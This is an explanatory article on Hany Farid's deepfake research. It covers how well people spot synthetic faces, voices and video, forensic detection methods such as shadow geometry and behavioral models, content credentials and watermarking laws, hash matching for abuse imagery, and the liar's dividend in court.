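# Hany Farid's research on deepfakes and his views on synthetic media policy

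## Farid's career, the kinds of deepfake, and whether people can spot them

Hany Farid is a computer scientist who works on digital forensics, the work of establishing whether a photograph, video or sound recording is genuine and, if it isn't, what someone did to it. Much of his recent research concerns deepfakes, meaning images, video and voice recordings that AI has made or altered (Farid also applies the word to generated text). According to his Dartmouth faculty page, *Hany Farid*, he earned his doctorate at the University of Pennsylvania in 1997 and spent two years in brain and cognitive sciences at MIT before joining Dartmouth College in 1999. He left in 2019 for the University of California, Berkeley, and returned to Dartmouth in mid-2026.

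Farid came to the subject partly by accident. He told Brunswick Group (2024) that he had come across a statement that digital images would be considered as authentic as 35mm negatives, and thought this was a bad idea. Two years later, on a break from teaching, he was pasting a friend's face onto a photograph of the tennis player Andre Agassi and had to enlarge the head to fit the body. Enlarging it added pixels, and he realized that those pixels could prove the manipulation. A measurable sign of how a file was made is called a forensic trace, and Farid has looked for such traces ever since. In November 2024, he described to a Senate subcommittee his 25 years of work against child sexual abuse material, online extremism, disinformation and, most recently, deepfakes (Senate Commerce Committee, *Protecting Consumers from Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud and Scams*, 2025).

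Farid also has a commercial stake in deepfake detection. He co-founded GetReal Security, earlier called GetReal Labs, and NOVA's *The Deepfake Detective with Hany Farid* introduces him as its chief science officer. In Scientific American's *A deepfake can ruin you before breakfast*, he explains that the company began in 2022 by analysing files and now also has a product that monitors live Zoom, Teams and WebEx calls for impostors. He advises the Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-led group that promotes signed records of where a file came from, and writes a column for its website. He also sits on the board of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a nonprofit that campaigns against non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual images of a person, real or generated, that someone makes or shares without consent. Because GetReal sells detection, it gains when people conclude that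 they can't trust their own eyes. That doesn't make Farid's findings wrong, but it is a good reason to separate what he has measured from what he asserts.

### The kinds of deepfake

Some deepfakes show people or places that never existed. Until a few years ago, people usually made them with a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which pits two neural networks against each other. The generator starts from random pixels and produces a picture. The discriminator, which has access to real photographs, tries to distinguish the picture from them. The generator uses that feedback to improve, and the process repeats until the discriminator can no longer tell the difference. Diffusion models have since replaced GANs for much of this work. They learn to remove noise from images, and they make a new image by starting with pure noise and removing it step by step, usually guided by a written prompt.

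Other deepfakes impersonate somebody in particular. In his written testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, Farid separated several types:

- A **face swap** replaces the face in an existing video, roughly from eyebrows to chin, with another person's.
- A **lip sync** leaves the face alone and changes only the mouth, so that it fits a new audio track.
- An **avatar** brings a single photograph to life by copying the movements of another person.

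The audio for a lip sync usually comes from a voice clone, an AI-generated voice that imitates a particular person. Cloning takes as little as 30 seconds of recorded speech, according to The Cairo Review's *The Future of Democracy in the Age of Deepfakes*, and scammers commonly combine the two to make a celebrity or politician appear to promote a scam.

People shown in recent deepfakes may have chosen to appear in them. OpenAI's video app Sora let users record their face and voice once and then put themselves in any scene they could describe. Farid tried it in the Content Authenticity Initiative's *This Month in Generative AI* (2025) and got a video of himself in a hot air balloon over the pyramids, explaining what an eigenvector is. He thought the likeness wasn't perfect but the mathematics was right.

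### Faces

Before the 2020 US election, a 17-year-old high school student created a Twitter account for a fictional congressional candidate, using a profile picture from a website that displays GAN-generated faces. Twitter verified the account. In *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, Nightingale and Farid (2022) tested whether people could tell such faces from real ones. They matched 400 faces from StyleGAN2, a GAN made by the chip company NVIDIA, with 400 photographs of real people by age, race, gender and general appearance. Each of 315 paid participants looked at 128 of the 800 faces, one at a time, and judged whether each was real or synthetic.

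Tossing a coin would have given 50% correct answers. The participants averaged 48.2%.

The researchers then taught a new group of 219 people which flaws to look for and told them after every face whether they had answered correctly. This group's accuracy was 59.0%, about eleven points higher than the earlier group's, but they had much more coaching than people get while scrolling through a feed.

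Surprisingly, people rated synthetic faces as slightly more trustworthy than real ones. The researchers had hoped that fake faces might seem less trustworthy, even to people who couldn't say what was wrong with them. Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces* reports that 223 further participants rated faces from 1 (very untrustworthy) to 7 (very trustworthy), and that the synthetic faces averaged 7.7% higher, a difference of only about a third of a point. Smiling doesn't explain the difference, since more of the real faces were smiling (65.5% against 58.8%). Nightingale and Farid suggested that GAN faces come out close to the average human face, and that people tend to trust average faces.

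These findings concern only one generator, now long out of date. Alexis McGuire of Lancaster University led a follow-up with Nightingale, Farid and two others, *AI-Generated Faces are Becoming More Trustworthy*, which added faces from a diffusion model. According to Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers*, 169 people sorted 96 faces with 58.4% accuracy and found the diffusion faces less realistic than the older GAN faces. But a separate group trusted the diffusion faces most, rating them 4.70 out of 7, compared with 4.36 for GAN faces and 4.03 for real ones. McGuire suggests that realism and trustworthiness may be separate judgments that involve different psychological processes.

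People did better still in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026), which Nightingale co-wrote without Farid. In that study, 172 people aged 18 to 30 saw a mix of real faces and faces that McGuire's team had made with Adobe's Firefly, each for 2.75 seconds. They got 65.5% right. They also rated the Firefly faces as slightly more likely to stand out in a crowd than the real ones, which fits poorly with the idea that people trust synthetic faces because they look average.

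The 2022 claim that people cannot tell real images from synthetic ones held for StyleGAN2 portraits but has not held for every generator since. Results are similar for pictures without people. In *What you see is not what you get anymore*, published in November 2025, participants correctly identified 63.7% of landscapes, buildings and interiors, which is better than chance.

### Voices

In January 2024, an estimated tens of thousands of Democratic voters got a phone call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. A magician had made the recording for $150 with ElevenLabs, a service that offers instant voice cloning from $5 a month. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested listeners on clones from the same service. They used recordings of 220 American speakers, each answering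 32 prompts, and gave ElevenLabs only the first two recordings of each person. The clone then spoke the same words as the real person had in the other recordings.

The experiment had two halves, and its two best-known figures, 80% and 60%, come from different halves and don't measure the same thing.

The 80% figure measures how often listeners took a voice clone for the real speaker. A group of 304 listeners, who weren't told that AI was involved, heard pairs of clips with different words in each and judged whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other was that speaker's clone, the typical listener answered "same person" about 80% of the time (the median was 83.3%). Pairs of real clips are a more useful comparison than 50%, because a listener who answered "same" every time would score 100%. The result for clones was much closer to the result for one real speaker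 than for two similar-sounding people, but below the former: the median listener answered "same" every time when both real clips came from one speaker, and 11.1% of the time when they came from two people whom the researchers had picked for their similar voices.

The 60% figure comes from a test of naturalness. A different group of 300 people heard single clips, half of them cloned, and judged whether each voice was real or AI-generated. In this test, a higher score means that listeners did better, and guessing gives 50%. Listeners correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. One in five did no better than chance on the clones.

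Someone could pass one test and fail the other without contradiction, because they can think a voice sounds like their brother's and also think a machine produced it. But people answering the phone recognize a familiar voice without trying, and they only consider whether it is fake if they are already suspicious.

Listeners correctly identified only 67.4% of genuine recordings, wrongly dismissing almost a third as AI, an error that Farid calls a false positive. People who make this mistake so often are easily persuaded when a liar dismisses real evidence as a deepfake. This advantage for liars is known as the liar's dividend, and in 2022 Nightingale and Farid already thought it was perhaps the greatest threat that deepfakes pose.

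The listeners were more accurate with longer clips and unscripted speech. In a small follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy was 56.7% for scripted clips and 76.7% for unscripted ones, although Barrington and colleagues could not fully separate the effect of spontaneity from that of length. These effects may explain why accuracy was lower in the study by Ivory and colleagues, who also used ElevenLabs clones but played each short sentence only once. Their listeners were correct 54.0% of the time over real and cloned voices together, compared with about 64% in the earlier study. People who felt sure about a voice were no more likely to be right, whereas for faces, confidence was at least slightly related to accuracy. How well someone spotted fake faces barely predicted how well they spotted fake voices.

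*Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, from March 2026, found that brief training did not make listeners better at telling real speech from synthetic, even though their brains responded differently to the two afterward.

Participants in all these voice studies knew to concentrate on the voice, and in the naturalness tasks they knew that some voices were fake, so people in ordinary life probably do worse. But Barrington's listeners had never met the speakers. A mother knows her son's voice far better than they knew the voices they heard, which might help her detect a clone, but the experiment did not test how much this would protect her during a distressing call in the middle of the night.

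### Video

The most recent figures for video come from other groups and depend heavily on which program made the fake. In *BabelFake* (2026), fluent speakers of the languages involved rated clips on a four-point scale from real to fake. They rated half of the clips from the two best face-swap programs real or probably real, compared with between 38% and 44% for three lip-sync programs and 11% for the weakest avatar program. They gave the same ratings to 87.6% of the genuine videos.

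With one lip-sync program, 67% of the fakes passed for real when the video kept the person's authentic audio, compared with 27% when the audio was not authentic. Some viewers may therefore have recognized these fakes from the audio.

The 24 viewers in *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) did better than the title implies, with 80.8% accuracy overall and 73.3% on the fakes. The sample was small, though, and accuracy fell to 46% on one curated subset of fakes. *SynthForensics* (2026) paired wholly synthetic videos of people with other clips. When the other clip was genuine footage, viewers chose the synthetic one as more realistic only 23.8% of the time, yet they flagged it as a possible fake only 40.2% of the time. Apparently, people can find a clip less realistic without suspecting that it is fake.

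These results show that ordinary viewers can spot some fakes, but not reliably. They probably overstate this ability, because participants are looking for fakes and researchers can only test fakes that existed when they designed the study. We can therefore learn little from an experiment published in late 2026 about the generators released that autumn.

### Farid's own eyes

In July 2026, Farid told WBUR's Here & Now that he no longer trusts his own eyes to verify an image or a video (*He's trained in spotting deepfakes*, 2026). According to the programme's summary, he also said that deepfakes were evading tools he had built to catch them. In *World's Best Deepfake Expert Can't Detect AI Videos*, Schaper quotes Farid's prediction to *The New York Times*: "Within a year or two, our whole visual system will be utterly useless."

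This is one expert's testimony, not a scored test, and Farid has detection software to sell. But he admits that fakes get past his own tools, which a salesman would be unlikely to volunteer. He may also see harder cases than the volunteers in an experiment do. He says lawyers bring him disputed recordings almost every day, and often other people have already failed to settle them. "Utterly useless" is a forecast, and in some tests viewers in 2026 still caught most of the fakes.

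His other striking claim of the year has less support. CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026) reports his estimate that half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake. The network's summary gives no method for this figure, which is an expert's guess. A count would need a sample, a threshold for "widely viewed" and a definition of "fake". The definition alone could change the answer enormously, depending on whether it includes old photographs with false captions or only machine-generated content. His perception experiments can't supply the figure because they measure how well people judge fakes, not how many are in circulation.

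### What he tells people to do

Farid argued in a *Business Insider* essay, which Ground News summarises in *I've studied deepfakes for 2 decades*, that ordinary people can hardly identify a fake by sight any more. Looking for misshapen hands or odd shadows is therefore poor protection. He instead recommends checks that work no matter how good the fake is.

One is a safety word, which a family agrees on in advance and a caller must give in an emergency. Farid and his wife have one, which they use only "if something dramatic happens", such as a call about an accident or a kidnapping. He likes that it is low-tech, and described it to Scientific American as "an analog solution to a digital problem".

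The other is to hang up and call back. Barrington and colleagues had instead suggested keeping a suspicious caller talking and asking open-ended questions, since listeners did better with long, unscripted speech. They also advised ignoring background noise, which many participants had relied on but which didn't help. Keeping the caller talking still relies on the listener to recognize a fake voice, though, and it gives a scammer more time to work. Calling back avoids both problems.

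A lawyer working with Farid on a sensitive case got a call about the case from someone impersonating Farid, using his number and his voice. The lawyer grew suspicious and called Farid back to ask whether it had been him. It hadn't, and they used a code word for the rest of the case.

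## How Farid tests an image, a video or a voice

Safety words and call-backs don't help an editor who receives an anonymous video and has nobody to call, so the editor must look for evidence in the recording itself. Farid looks for three kinds of forensic trace. Physical and geometric traces, such as the directions of shadows, can prove that parts of a picture don't belong to the same scene. A person's habits of movement can show that the politician in a video doesn't move like the real one. Software trained on many real and fake examples can find statistical patterns that make a file resemble the output of AI generators, though often nobody can say what those patterns are.

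### Shadows and perspective

According to Longreads (2026), a forged photograph from the 2004 US presidential campaign helped Farid realize that physics could expose fakes. It showed the candidate John Kerry next to the actress Jane Fonda. *Exposing Photo Manipulation with Inconsistent Shadows* (Kee, O'Brien and Farid, 2013) later presented a test based on simple geometry.

Light travels in straight lines, so a point in shadow, the point on the object that blocks its light, and the light source all lie on one line. Straight lines stay straight in a photograph, apart from lens distortion, which software can remove. A line drawn on the photograph from a shadow point through the matching object point must therefore pass through the light source's position in the image, which may lie beyond the picture's edge. If the sun is the only light source, the lines from all the shadows must meet at one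 point.

In an invented example, with height measured upwards, an object point at (2,4) casts its shadow at (3,2). The line from the shadow to the object moves one unit left for every two up, so it continues through (1,6) and (0,8). Another object point at (4,4) has its shadow at (6,2), and that line also passes through (0,8), so the light must be there. An object point at (6,4) should then cast its shadow at (9,2). If the shadow falls at (7,2) instead, its line runs parallel to the first one and never reaches (0,8), so no single light could have produced all three shadows.

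In real photographs, it is often hard to tell which point on an object cast a particular bit of shadow. Kee and colleagues therefore ask the analyst only for a range. The analyst picks a point in the shadow and draws two lines from it that comfortably enclose whatever could have cast it. The light must lie somewhere inside this wedge. Shading on a rounded surface, such as a fold in a shirt, gives a weaker constraint that rules out only half of the image plane. Each boundary line becomes an inequality:

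n · (x − p) ≥ 0

Here x is the light's unknown position, p is a point on the line, and n is an arrow pointing at right angles from the line to the permitted side. A computer looks for a position x that satisfies every inequality. If there isn't one, it finds the position that breaks them by the smallest total amount, then picks out a small set of shadows that are inconsistent with one another. It also repeats the calculation with the wedges reversed, in case the light was behind the camera.

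One wedge is weak evidence, because in the team's simulations a randomly placed light typically had a 73% chance of satisfying one constraint. The chance fell to 10% for five constraints and 1% for twenty. The researchers then simulated about a million composite pictures whose parts had different lighting. With 10 constraints, the two light directions had to differ by 100 degrees before the test caught 80% of the fakes. With 50 constraints, a difference of 10 degrees was enough. The test never rejected an authentic scene in these simulations, but Farid warns in his 2015 guide *Photo Forensics* that the result is only as accurate as the lines the analyst draws.

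The test assumes one dominant light, and a knowledgeable forger can beat it. Kee and colleagues did so by sliding a toy robot's shadow along the lines from the light. A pass therefore shows only that the shadows are plausible, while a failure is strong evidence of manipulation if the analyst marked the shadows correctly. The 1969 moon landing photograph passed the test, although conspiracy theorists consider its shadows impossible.

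In 2022, Farid applied similar geometry to pictures from DALL·E 2, OpenAI's text-to-image generator at the time. Such generators don't explicitly model a three-dimensional scene, so he suspected their perspective might be wrong. For *Perspective (In)consistency of Paint by Text*, he generated 25 pictures of kitchens with tiled floors. The lines between the tiles converged correctly to within a few pixels, but the countertops didn't fit the same perspective in any of the pictures. The shadows of cubes on a sunny sidewalk were also inconsistent in all 25 pictures. Reflections had worse errors, and in 22 of 25 pictures of a toy dinosaur and a mirror, the reflection obviously didn't belong to the scene.

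Farid (2022), in *Lighting (In)consistency of Paint by Text*, estimated the light falling on concrete spheres from the brightness across their surfaces. Typical lighting in 50 generated pictures matched that in 50 photographs fairly well, with an R² of 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match. Spheres within the same generated picture should have had the same lighting, but it matched less closely (R² of 0.54 to 0.69). Farid did not repeat this comparison on photographs, so some of the disagreement may have come from his measurements.

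These results are now dated. Farid already thought it might be only a matter of time before larger models got perspective right, and Kupferschmidt (2026) reports in *Deepfakes are everywhere* that sophisticated fakes increasingly challenge his physical methods. The geometry still holds, but it can only expose fakes from generators that still get it wrong.

### One person's habits

Barack Obama tends to tilt his head up when he smiles and down when he frowns. An impersonator may not reproduce this habit, and a lip sync can break it by changing only the mouth. In *Protecting World Leaders Against Deep Fakes* (2019), Agarwal, Farid and colleagues used such habits to build models of five US politicians.

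In every frame, their software measures the strength of 16 facial movements (such as raising the inner eyebrows), two rotations of the head, and the width and opening of the mouth. For each ten-second clip, it then calculates how closely each pair of these 20 measurements rises and falls together, which gives 190 correlations.

The team trained each model only on real footage of the politician, though they used videos of other people to tune its settings. The model draws a boundary around the real clips and treats anything outside it as fake, so they didn't need a large collection of fakes, which would soon have been out of date.

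In the version of *Protecting World Leaders Against Deep Fakes* (2019) submitted for review, the Obama model had an average AUC of 0.93 on ten-second clips and 0.98 on longer segments. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. Heavy recompression, which destroys many pixel-level traces, barely changed the results of a refined version of the model.

The original model has a serious weakness that the averages don't show. When the researchers set it to let through only 1% of lip-sync clips, it misclassified 70% of Obama's real ten-second clips as fake. Keeping only the 29 most useful correlations raised the AUC for lip syncs from 0.83 to 0.95, but the team used some fakes to choose those correlations.

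The context of the footage mattered even more. The researchers had trained the model on Obama's weekly addresses, and its AUC fell to 0.61 on interviews in which he looked away from the camera or paused to think. Adding interviews to the training footage raised the AUC only to 0.82. The model could therefore mistake a real video of a politician behaving unusually for a deepfake.

In March 2022, a crude deepfake showed Ukraine's President Zelenskyy surrendering to Russia. In *Protecting President Zelenskyy against Deep Fakes* (2022), Matyáš Boháček, then at a secondary school in Prague, and Farid responded by adding gestures to the facial model. They tracked the horizontal and vertical positions of both shoulders, elbows and wrists, which brought the model to 32 measurements and 496 pairs. They trained it on real footage from a 506-minute collection. The table gives the percentage of ten-second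 clips that each model classified correctly, except that the general detector, which had done best in an earlier public contest, classified whole videos.

| Model | Other world leaders | Other people | Real Zelenskyy | Commissioned lip syncs | Deepfake found online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face only | 91.7 | 91.1 | 94.7 | 17.4 | 83.9 |
| Gestures only | 77.4 | 95.7 | 95.0 | 12.1 | 33.3 |
| Face and gestures | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 94.9 | 100.0 |
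| General detector | 73.1 | 84.5 | 93.5 | 13.3 | 1.7 |

The combination did far better than either part, probably because Zelenskyy's head and arms move together in a characteristic way. But the researchers had only four actual deepfake videos of him, totaling about three minutes. They divided overlapping clips at random between training and testing, so nearly identical footage could appear in both, which may have inflated the 97.1% figure for real clips.

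The method needs hours of footage of each person, so it works better for presidents than for private citizens. Boháček and Farid expected the combination of face and gestures to stay reliable for "at least a few years", and more than four years have passed since then.

Farid has also helped develop a test that looks for a heartbeat. Blood flow slightly changes the color of a person's face, so he can sometimes measure a pulse in a video, but an AI avatar showed none, according to a *New York Times* profile reposted by the UCLA Faculty Association (2026).

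### Patterns learned from data

Some of Farid's detectors learn the differences between real and fake recordings from examples of both. *Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection* (Barrington, Barua and colleagues, 2023), which Farid co-wrote, compared three ways of describing a voice. The simplest used pauses and loudness. Real speakers paused more. In one collection, the pause measure averaged 27% of a clip's length for real speech and 14% for synthetic speech. The second used 20 general acoustic measurements that software selected from 6,373. The third used 192 numbers from a neural network originally trained to recognize speakers.

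Their main test used 13,100 real recordings of one woman reading aloud, along with clones of her voice from two commercial services, ElevenLabs and Uberduck, and a research collection called WaveFake. The researchers reported the equal error rate, which is the error rate when a detector mistakes real voices for clones as often as it mistakes clones for real voices. Guessing gives 50%. With the simpler of two classifiers, the neural network's features gave error rates of 0.0% for ElevenLabs, 0.1% for Uberduck and 3.3% for WaveFake. Pauses and loudness, the features that people can most easily understand, gave 24.9%, 47.2% and 48.5%, which is little better than guessing for Uberduck and WaveFake.

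The researchers then added noise to some recordings and recompressed others, as a scammer or a messaging app might. The error rate for the neural network's features rose to 13.2% when the test combined all three sources of clones. A version for many speakers was almost perfect on clean recordings, but its fakes all came from ElevenLabs. The researchers never tested a detector on a cloning service that was missing from its training data.

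Bohacek and Farid (2024), in *Human Action CLIPs*, revised in June 2025, tested a way to tell AI-generated video of people from real footage. They collected 3,100 clips of people dancing, cooking and doing other everyday things from seven text-to-video generators, and 100 matching real clips from a stock-footage site. They first hoped to find physically implausible movements by reconstructing the body in three dimensions, but they couldn't do this reliably. Instead, they used CLIP, a neural network that represents images and captions as lists of numbers so that software can compare them. A classifier used these numbers to judge each frame, and the majority of frames decided the verdict on the video.

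The best version classified 99.2% of videos correctly, averaged over real and fake ones. When the researchers tested a simpler version on videos from a generator left out of its training data, accuracy ranged from 91.9% to 96.7%, depending on the generator. But accuracy fell to 72.8% when they reduced videos to a quarter of their original resolution, and to 51.0%, roughly the same as guessing, at a tenth.

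The detector also failed on face swaps and lip syncs. It flagged 93.1% of these fakes but recognized only 15.2% of the real webcam videos, so it labeled most videos fake, real or not. Bohacek and Farid say they don't fully understand which properties of AI video their method picks up.

### False alarms and explanations

If 10 of 10,000 calls are fake, a detector that catches 99% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of real calls would catch about 10 fakes but also flag about 100 real calls. Only about 10 of its 110 alarms would be right. For 10 out of 11 alarms to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only one real call in 10,000. Bohacek and Farid's best video detector misjudged 1.5% of real videos, which would mean about 150 false alarms in a similar batch.

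The same 99% detector would be much more useful for recordings that people already dispute. If half of 100 such recordings were fake, it would flag about 50, nearly all of them correctly. Accuracy figures therefore mean little unless we know how common fakes are among the recordings the detector will check.

Farid wants few false positives and findings he can explain, because false positives can discredit honest people and real evidence. Kee and colleagues argued that their shadow test replaces the vague question of whether the lighting looks right with the more objective question of whether the analyst matched each shadow to the right part of an object. An editor can check the lines on the photograph, but nobody can check 192 numbers from a neural network in the same way, even though analyzing those numbers detected cloned voices far better than analyzing pauses did.

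### Live calls and files

Farid argues that live streams are easier to check than files, and his published results offer some indirect support. A file may have passed through several apps that shrank or recompressed it, and both the voice detector and the video detector perform worse after such changes. Software inside a call can examine the stream before anyone reposts it. It can also analyze more footage as the call continues, and longer clips improved the Obama model's results, raising its average AUC from 0.80 at two seconds to 0.98 at twenty.

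But none of these experiments used a live call. Calls can also have poor connections. Nearly all of them are genuine, so even a low false positive rate would produce many false alarms. Farid also has a financial interest in the argument, through GetReal's call monitor. An independent test of such products on ordinary calls would be better evidence.

### The Tomahawk video

On February 28, 2026, at the start of the war in Iran, an explosion at a school in Minab killed more than 165 people. President Trump said Iran was responsible. Iran's semiofficial Mehr news agency then circulated a video, and the investigative group Bellingcat shared a three-second clip from it, according to Global News. The footage showed what Bellingcat identified as a likely American Tomahawk missile hitting a compound meters from the school, the Associated Press reported in *New footage raises likelihood the US struck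 an Iranian school*.

*The Washington Post* asked Farid and Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, to examine the footage. The Online Citizen's *US Tomahawk missile linked to Iran school strike* (2026) describes their analyses, neither of which found any sign of manipulation. Farid plotted the missile's path and found that it was straight. Because the camera moved between frames, a forger would have had to adjust the missile's position each time to match, which Farid considered difficult. Lyu looked for artefacts of AI generation and found none.

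This finding did not establish who fired the missile or what hit the school. Eight munitions experts consulted by the *Post* identified the weapon as a Tomahawk, and Bellingcat worked out where the video had been filmed. The location was a reason to trust the footage because, according to Michigan Public (2026), AI-generated videos of the war typically lacked details of a specific place unless it was already well known. The case against forgery was strong because several independent checks agreed.

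Mehr circulated the video on Sunday, March 8, and Farid's conclusion was in print by Monday, March 9, so his check took at most about a day. Even an investigation that fast is slow by the standards of social media. In the *Times* profile, Farid said of a viral post, "Within 20 minutes, the whole ballgame's basically over," though he was still confident that he could solve almost any case.

### Unfamiliar fakes

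Detectors often do well on the kinds of fake in their training data and much worse on others. Boháček and Farid describe a 2020 contest in which 2,116 teams competed for a million dollars. The best detector correctly classified only 65% of a set of new videos, half of which were real. Barrington and colleagues cite an independent voice study in which a detector's equal error rate rose from 3.2% on a standard test set to 33.9% on internet recordings of public figures. They also tested ElevenLabs' own detector, which made no mistakes on 50 real clips and 50 made with ElevenLabs but missed fakes from Uberduck and WaveFake.

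Researchers were still working on these weaknesses in 2026. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (Hopf, Timofte and colleagues, 2026) reported on a competition for more robust detectors. *Benchmarking Spatial, Spectral, and Self-Supervised Cues for Face Forgery Detection* (2026) examined face-forgery detection under realistic degradation, and *FakeI2V-Bench* (2026) examined whether detectors designed for still images also work on video. Bohacek and Farid's results for unfamiliar generators are encouraging, but all the generators they tested date from 2024 or earlier, so someone choosing a detector in December 2026 would need to see it tested on fakes from that autumn.

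## Proving where a recording came from: content credentials, file matching and courts

A detector infers a file's origin from its content, and a new generator can defeat it. Two other approaches, provenance and matching, don't depend on how a fake looks or sounds. Provenance is a record of a file's origin, which a camera or an AI generator can write when it makes the file. Matching compares a file with a list of already identified files. Neither approach catches an unmarked fake that nobody has seen before, so they can't replace detection.

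### Following one picture

The main provenance standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). In his 2024 statement to the Senate Commerce Committee, Farid said that every AI generator should adopt it. He described metadata attached to the file, an imperceptible watermark in the content itself, and a "distinct digital signature" that software extracts from the content and can use to identify it after someone has stripped the metadata. This extracted signature is better called a fingerprint, because the metadata has its own cryptographic signature.

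Suppose someone asks an AI service for a picture of a flooded street. The service records that AI made the picture and which program it used. It computes a hash, a short code that changes completely if a single pixel changes, and signs both the record and the hash with a secret key. The signed record and hash are the picture's content credentials. Anyone can use the service's public key to check that the service signed them and that the picture hasn't changed. If the service follows the whole scheme, it also hides a watermark in the pixels and stores the picture's fingerprint in a database with a copy of the credentials.

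The user now crops and brightens the picture, so the old hash no longer matches. An editing program that follows the standard adds these edits to the record and signs the new version. Other programs may delete the credentials or leave them with the outdated hash. The watermark and the fingerprint usually survive, since they tolerate small changes.

When the user posts the picture on a social network, the network recompresses it and may discard the metadata. A screenshot loses the metadata too. If the watermark is still readable, software can use it to look up the stored credentials. Otherwise, software can recompute the fingerprint and search the database for a close match, but only if the service lets outsiders search. Heavy cropping or a deliberate attack can defeat both methods.

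### What a credential leaves open

A valid credential shows who signed a file and that nobody has altered it since, but the picture can still mislead. Someone can stage a scene in front of a camera that signs its photographs, point that camera at a screen showing a deepfake, or add a false caption to a genuine picture. A missing credential proves nothing, because many genuine pictures never had one and others have lost theirs.

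Content credentials are better at helping honest people show where their work came from than at catching liars. If a newspaper signs its photographs, readers can check whether a picture circulating under its name is really its own. This benefit is a better response to the common objection that credentials are easy to remove than the watermark and fingerprint, which address it only partly.

Forged labels are more worrying, since a forger could mark a real video as AI-generated to discredit it. Software can reject signatures from unknown signers, and an issuer can revoke a certificate that someone has abused. Nikon did this in 2025 after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign an image it hadn't captured. A watermark alone offers less protection, because anyone who learns how to write it can add it to a genuine picture. At the 2024 hearing, Senator John Hickenlooper described the COPIED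 Act, a bill that would create enforceable rules against tampering with labels. His committee had not yet considered it.

A record of the time, place or device could be dangerous for people who film abuses by soldiers or police. The standard only partly addresses this objection. It doesn't require a person's name and lets users leave out sensitive details, but leaving them out gives viewers less to check. If viewers come to expect credentials, they may also distrust footage from a witness with an old phone.

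Farid himself raised the problem of companies whose image generators don't use content credentials. Google at first withheld its image generator and OpenAI restricted access to its own, but Stability AI released Stable Diffusion without guardrails, which he thought made the other companies' caution largely irrelevant. Society, he wrote, is "at the mercy of the lowest common denominator". He wanted legislation and lawsuits to deal with companies that don't take part. He also called credentials "not infallible" and proposed that AI services verify their customers' identities, as banks do. That would help investigators trace a picture made on a company's website, but not one made with software on the abuser's computer.

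### Marking laws

Two laws now require parts of this scheme. The EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that software can read. The version adopted in 2024 set a start date of August 2, 2026, but the European Commission later proposed more time for systems already on the market.

California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in 2025, takes effect on the same date. It applies to generators with more than a million monthly users and covers images, video and audio, but not text. Providers must embed a hidden disclosure identifying the company and the system, and offer the public a free tool to check for it. From January 2027, large platforms must show users the provenance data in a file and must not knowingly remove it, which addresses the weakest step in the flooded street example. Neither law will do much to stop anonymous developers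 who ignore it.

Companies watermark text by changing the choice of words, because text has no pixels to hide a signal in. A language model picks each token (a word or part of one) partly at random, and the company can tilt that choice slightly toward tokens on a secret list. Suppose the list covers half of all tokens and the tilt raises their share to 60%. In 400 tokens, chance would give about 200 from the list, with a standard deviation of 10, so a count of 240 would be strong evidence of a watermark. In 25 tokens, the watermark would add only two or three, which is well within ordinary variation. The watermark is therefore hard to detect in short messages, and rewriting a long one weakens the signal.

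Anthropic introduced such a watermark in August 2026 to comply with the EU law, and Google was apparently already doing something similar with Gemini. Mike Masnick, in a post under Techdirt's *deepfakes* tag, argued that the EU had targeted a threat that never really materialized and that the burden would fall mostly on people who use AI properly. He has a point about text, where a watermark can expose someone who only wanted help with grammar. His argument applies less to a cloned voice, which can deceive a listener about who is speaking.

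### Matching known files

Farid helped Microsoft build PhotoDNA in 2009 to find copies of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM). PhotoDNA computes a perceptual hash, which stays nearly the same when a picture is resized, whereas the hash in a content credential changes completely and so is useless for finding resized copies. PhotoDNA converts the picture to grayscale at a standard size, divides it into a grid and measures how brightness changes within each cell. The result is a list of numbers, and two pictures count as copies if their lists are close enough.

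This example uses four invented numbers, though a real hash is much longer. If the original's hash is (12, 80, 45, 33) and a recompressed copy's is (13, 79, 45, 34), the differences add up to 3. An unrelated picture with the hash (70, 10, 52, 90) differs from the original by 192. With a limit of 20, software would accept the copy and reject the other picture. A higher limit would catch more heavily altered copies but also produce more false matches.

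Hash matching works well for CSAM because the same images circulate for years. Once an analyst has confirmed an image, platforms can share only its hash and block later copies without anyone having to look at it again. The scale makes automation essential. In his testimony, Farid said that reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for such material, rose from 132,000 in 2010 to 36 million in 2023. Better matching can itself raise these figures because they count reports rather than new images.

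Farid proposed a similar global database for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). StopNCII, a voluntary service, already worked this way. Victims compute a hash of the image on their own device and send participating platforms the hash rather than the picture. Such a database can spare victims from seeing the same image keep reappearing.

But it can only block images that somebody has already identified, and a newly generated picture matches nothing on the list. Farid told the senators that making a sexual deepfake of someone used to take thousands of photographs and now takes one. An abuser can therefore replace a blocked picture with a new one in moments. AI-generated CSAM poses the same problem, and the clearinghouse has received a small but steadily growing number of reports of it since 2023. For new images, Farid wanted generators to screen the user's prompt and the finished picture.

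### The liar's dividend in court

A signature on a recording would help rebut a false claim that it is a deepfake. Older recordings don't have that protection. In 2016, Elon Musk was recorded saying that two Tesla models could already drive themselves more safely than a person. After a man died in the crash of a self-driving Tesla, his family sued and pointed to Musk's safety claims. Musk's lawyers replied that he, like many public figures, was the subject of many deepfakes.

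This argument is a pure example of the liar's dividend, because it relied on Musk's fame and not on anything in the recording. Judge Evette Pennypacker rejected it, writing that famous people could otherwise say what they liked in public and then "hide behind the potential for their recorded statements being a deep fake".

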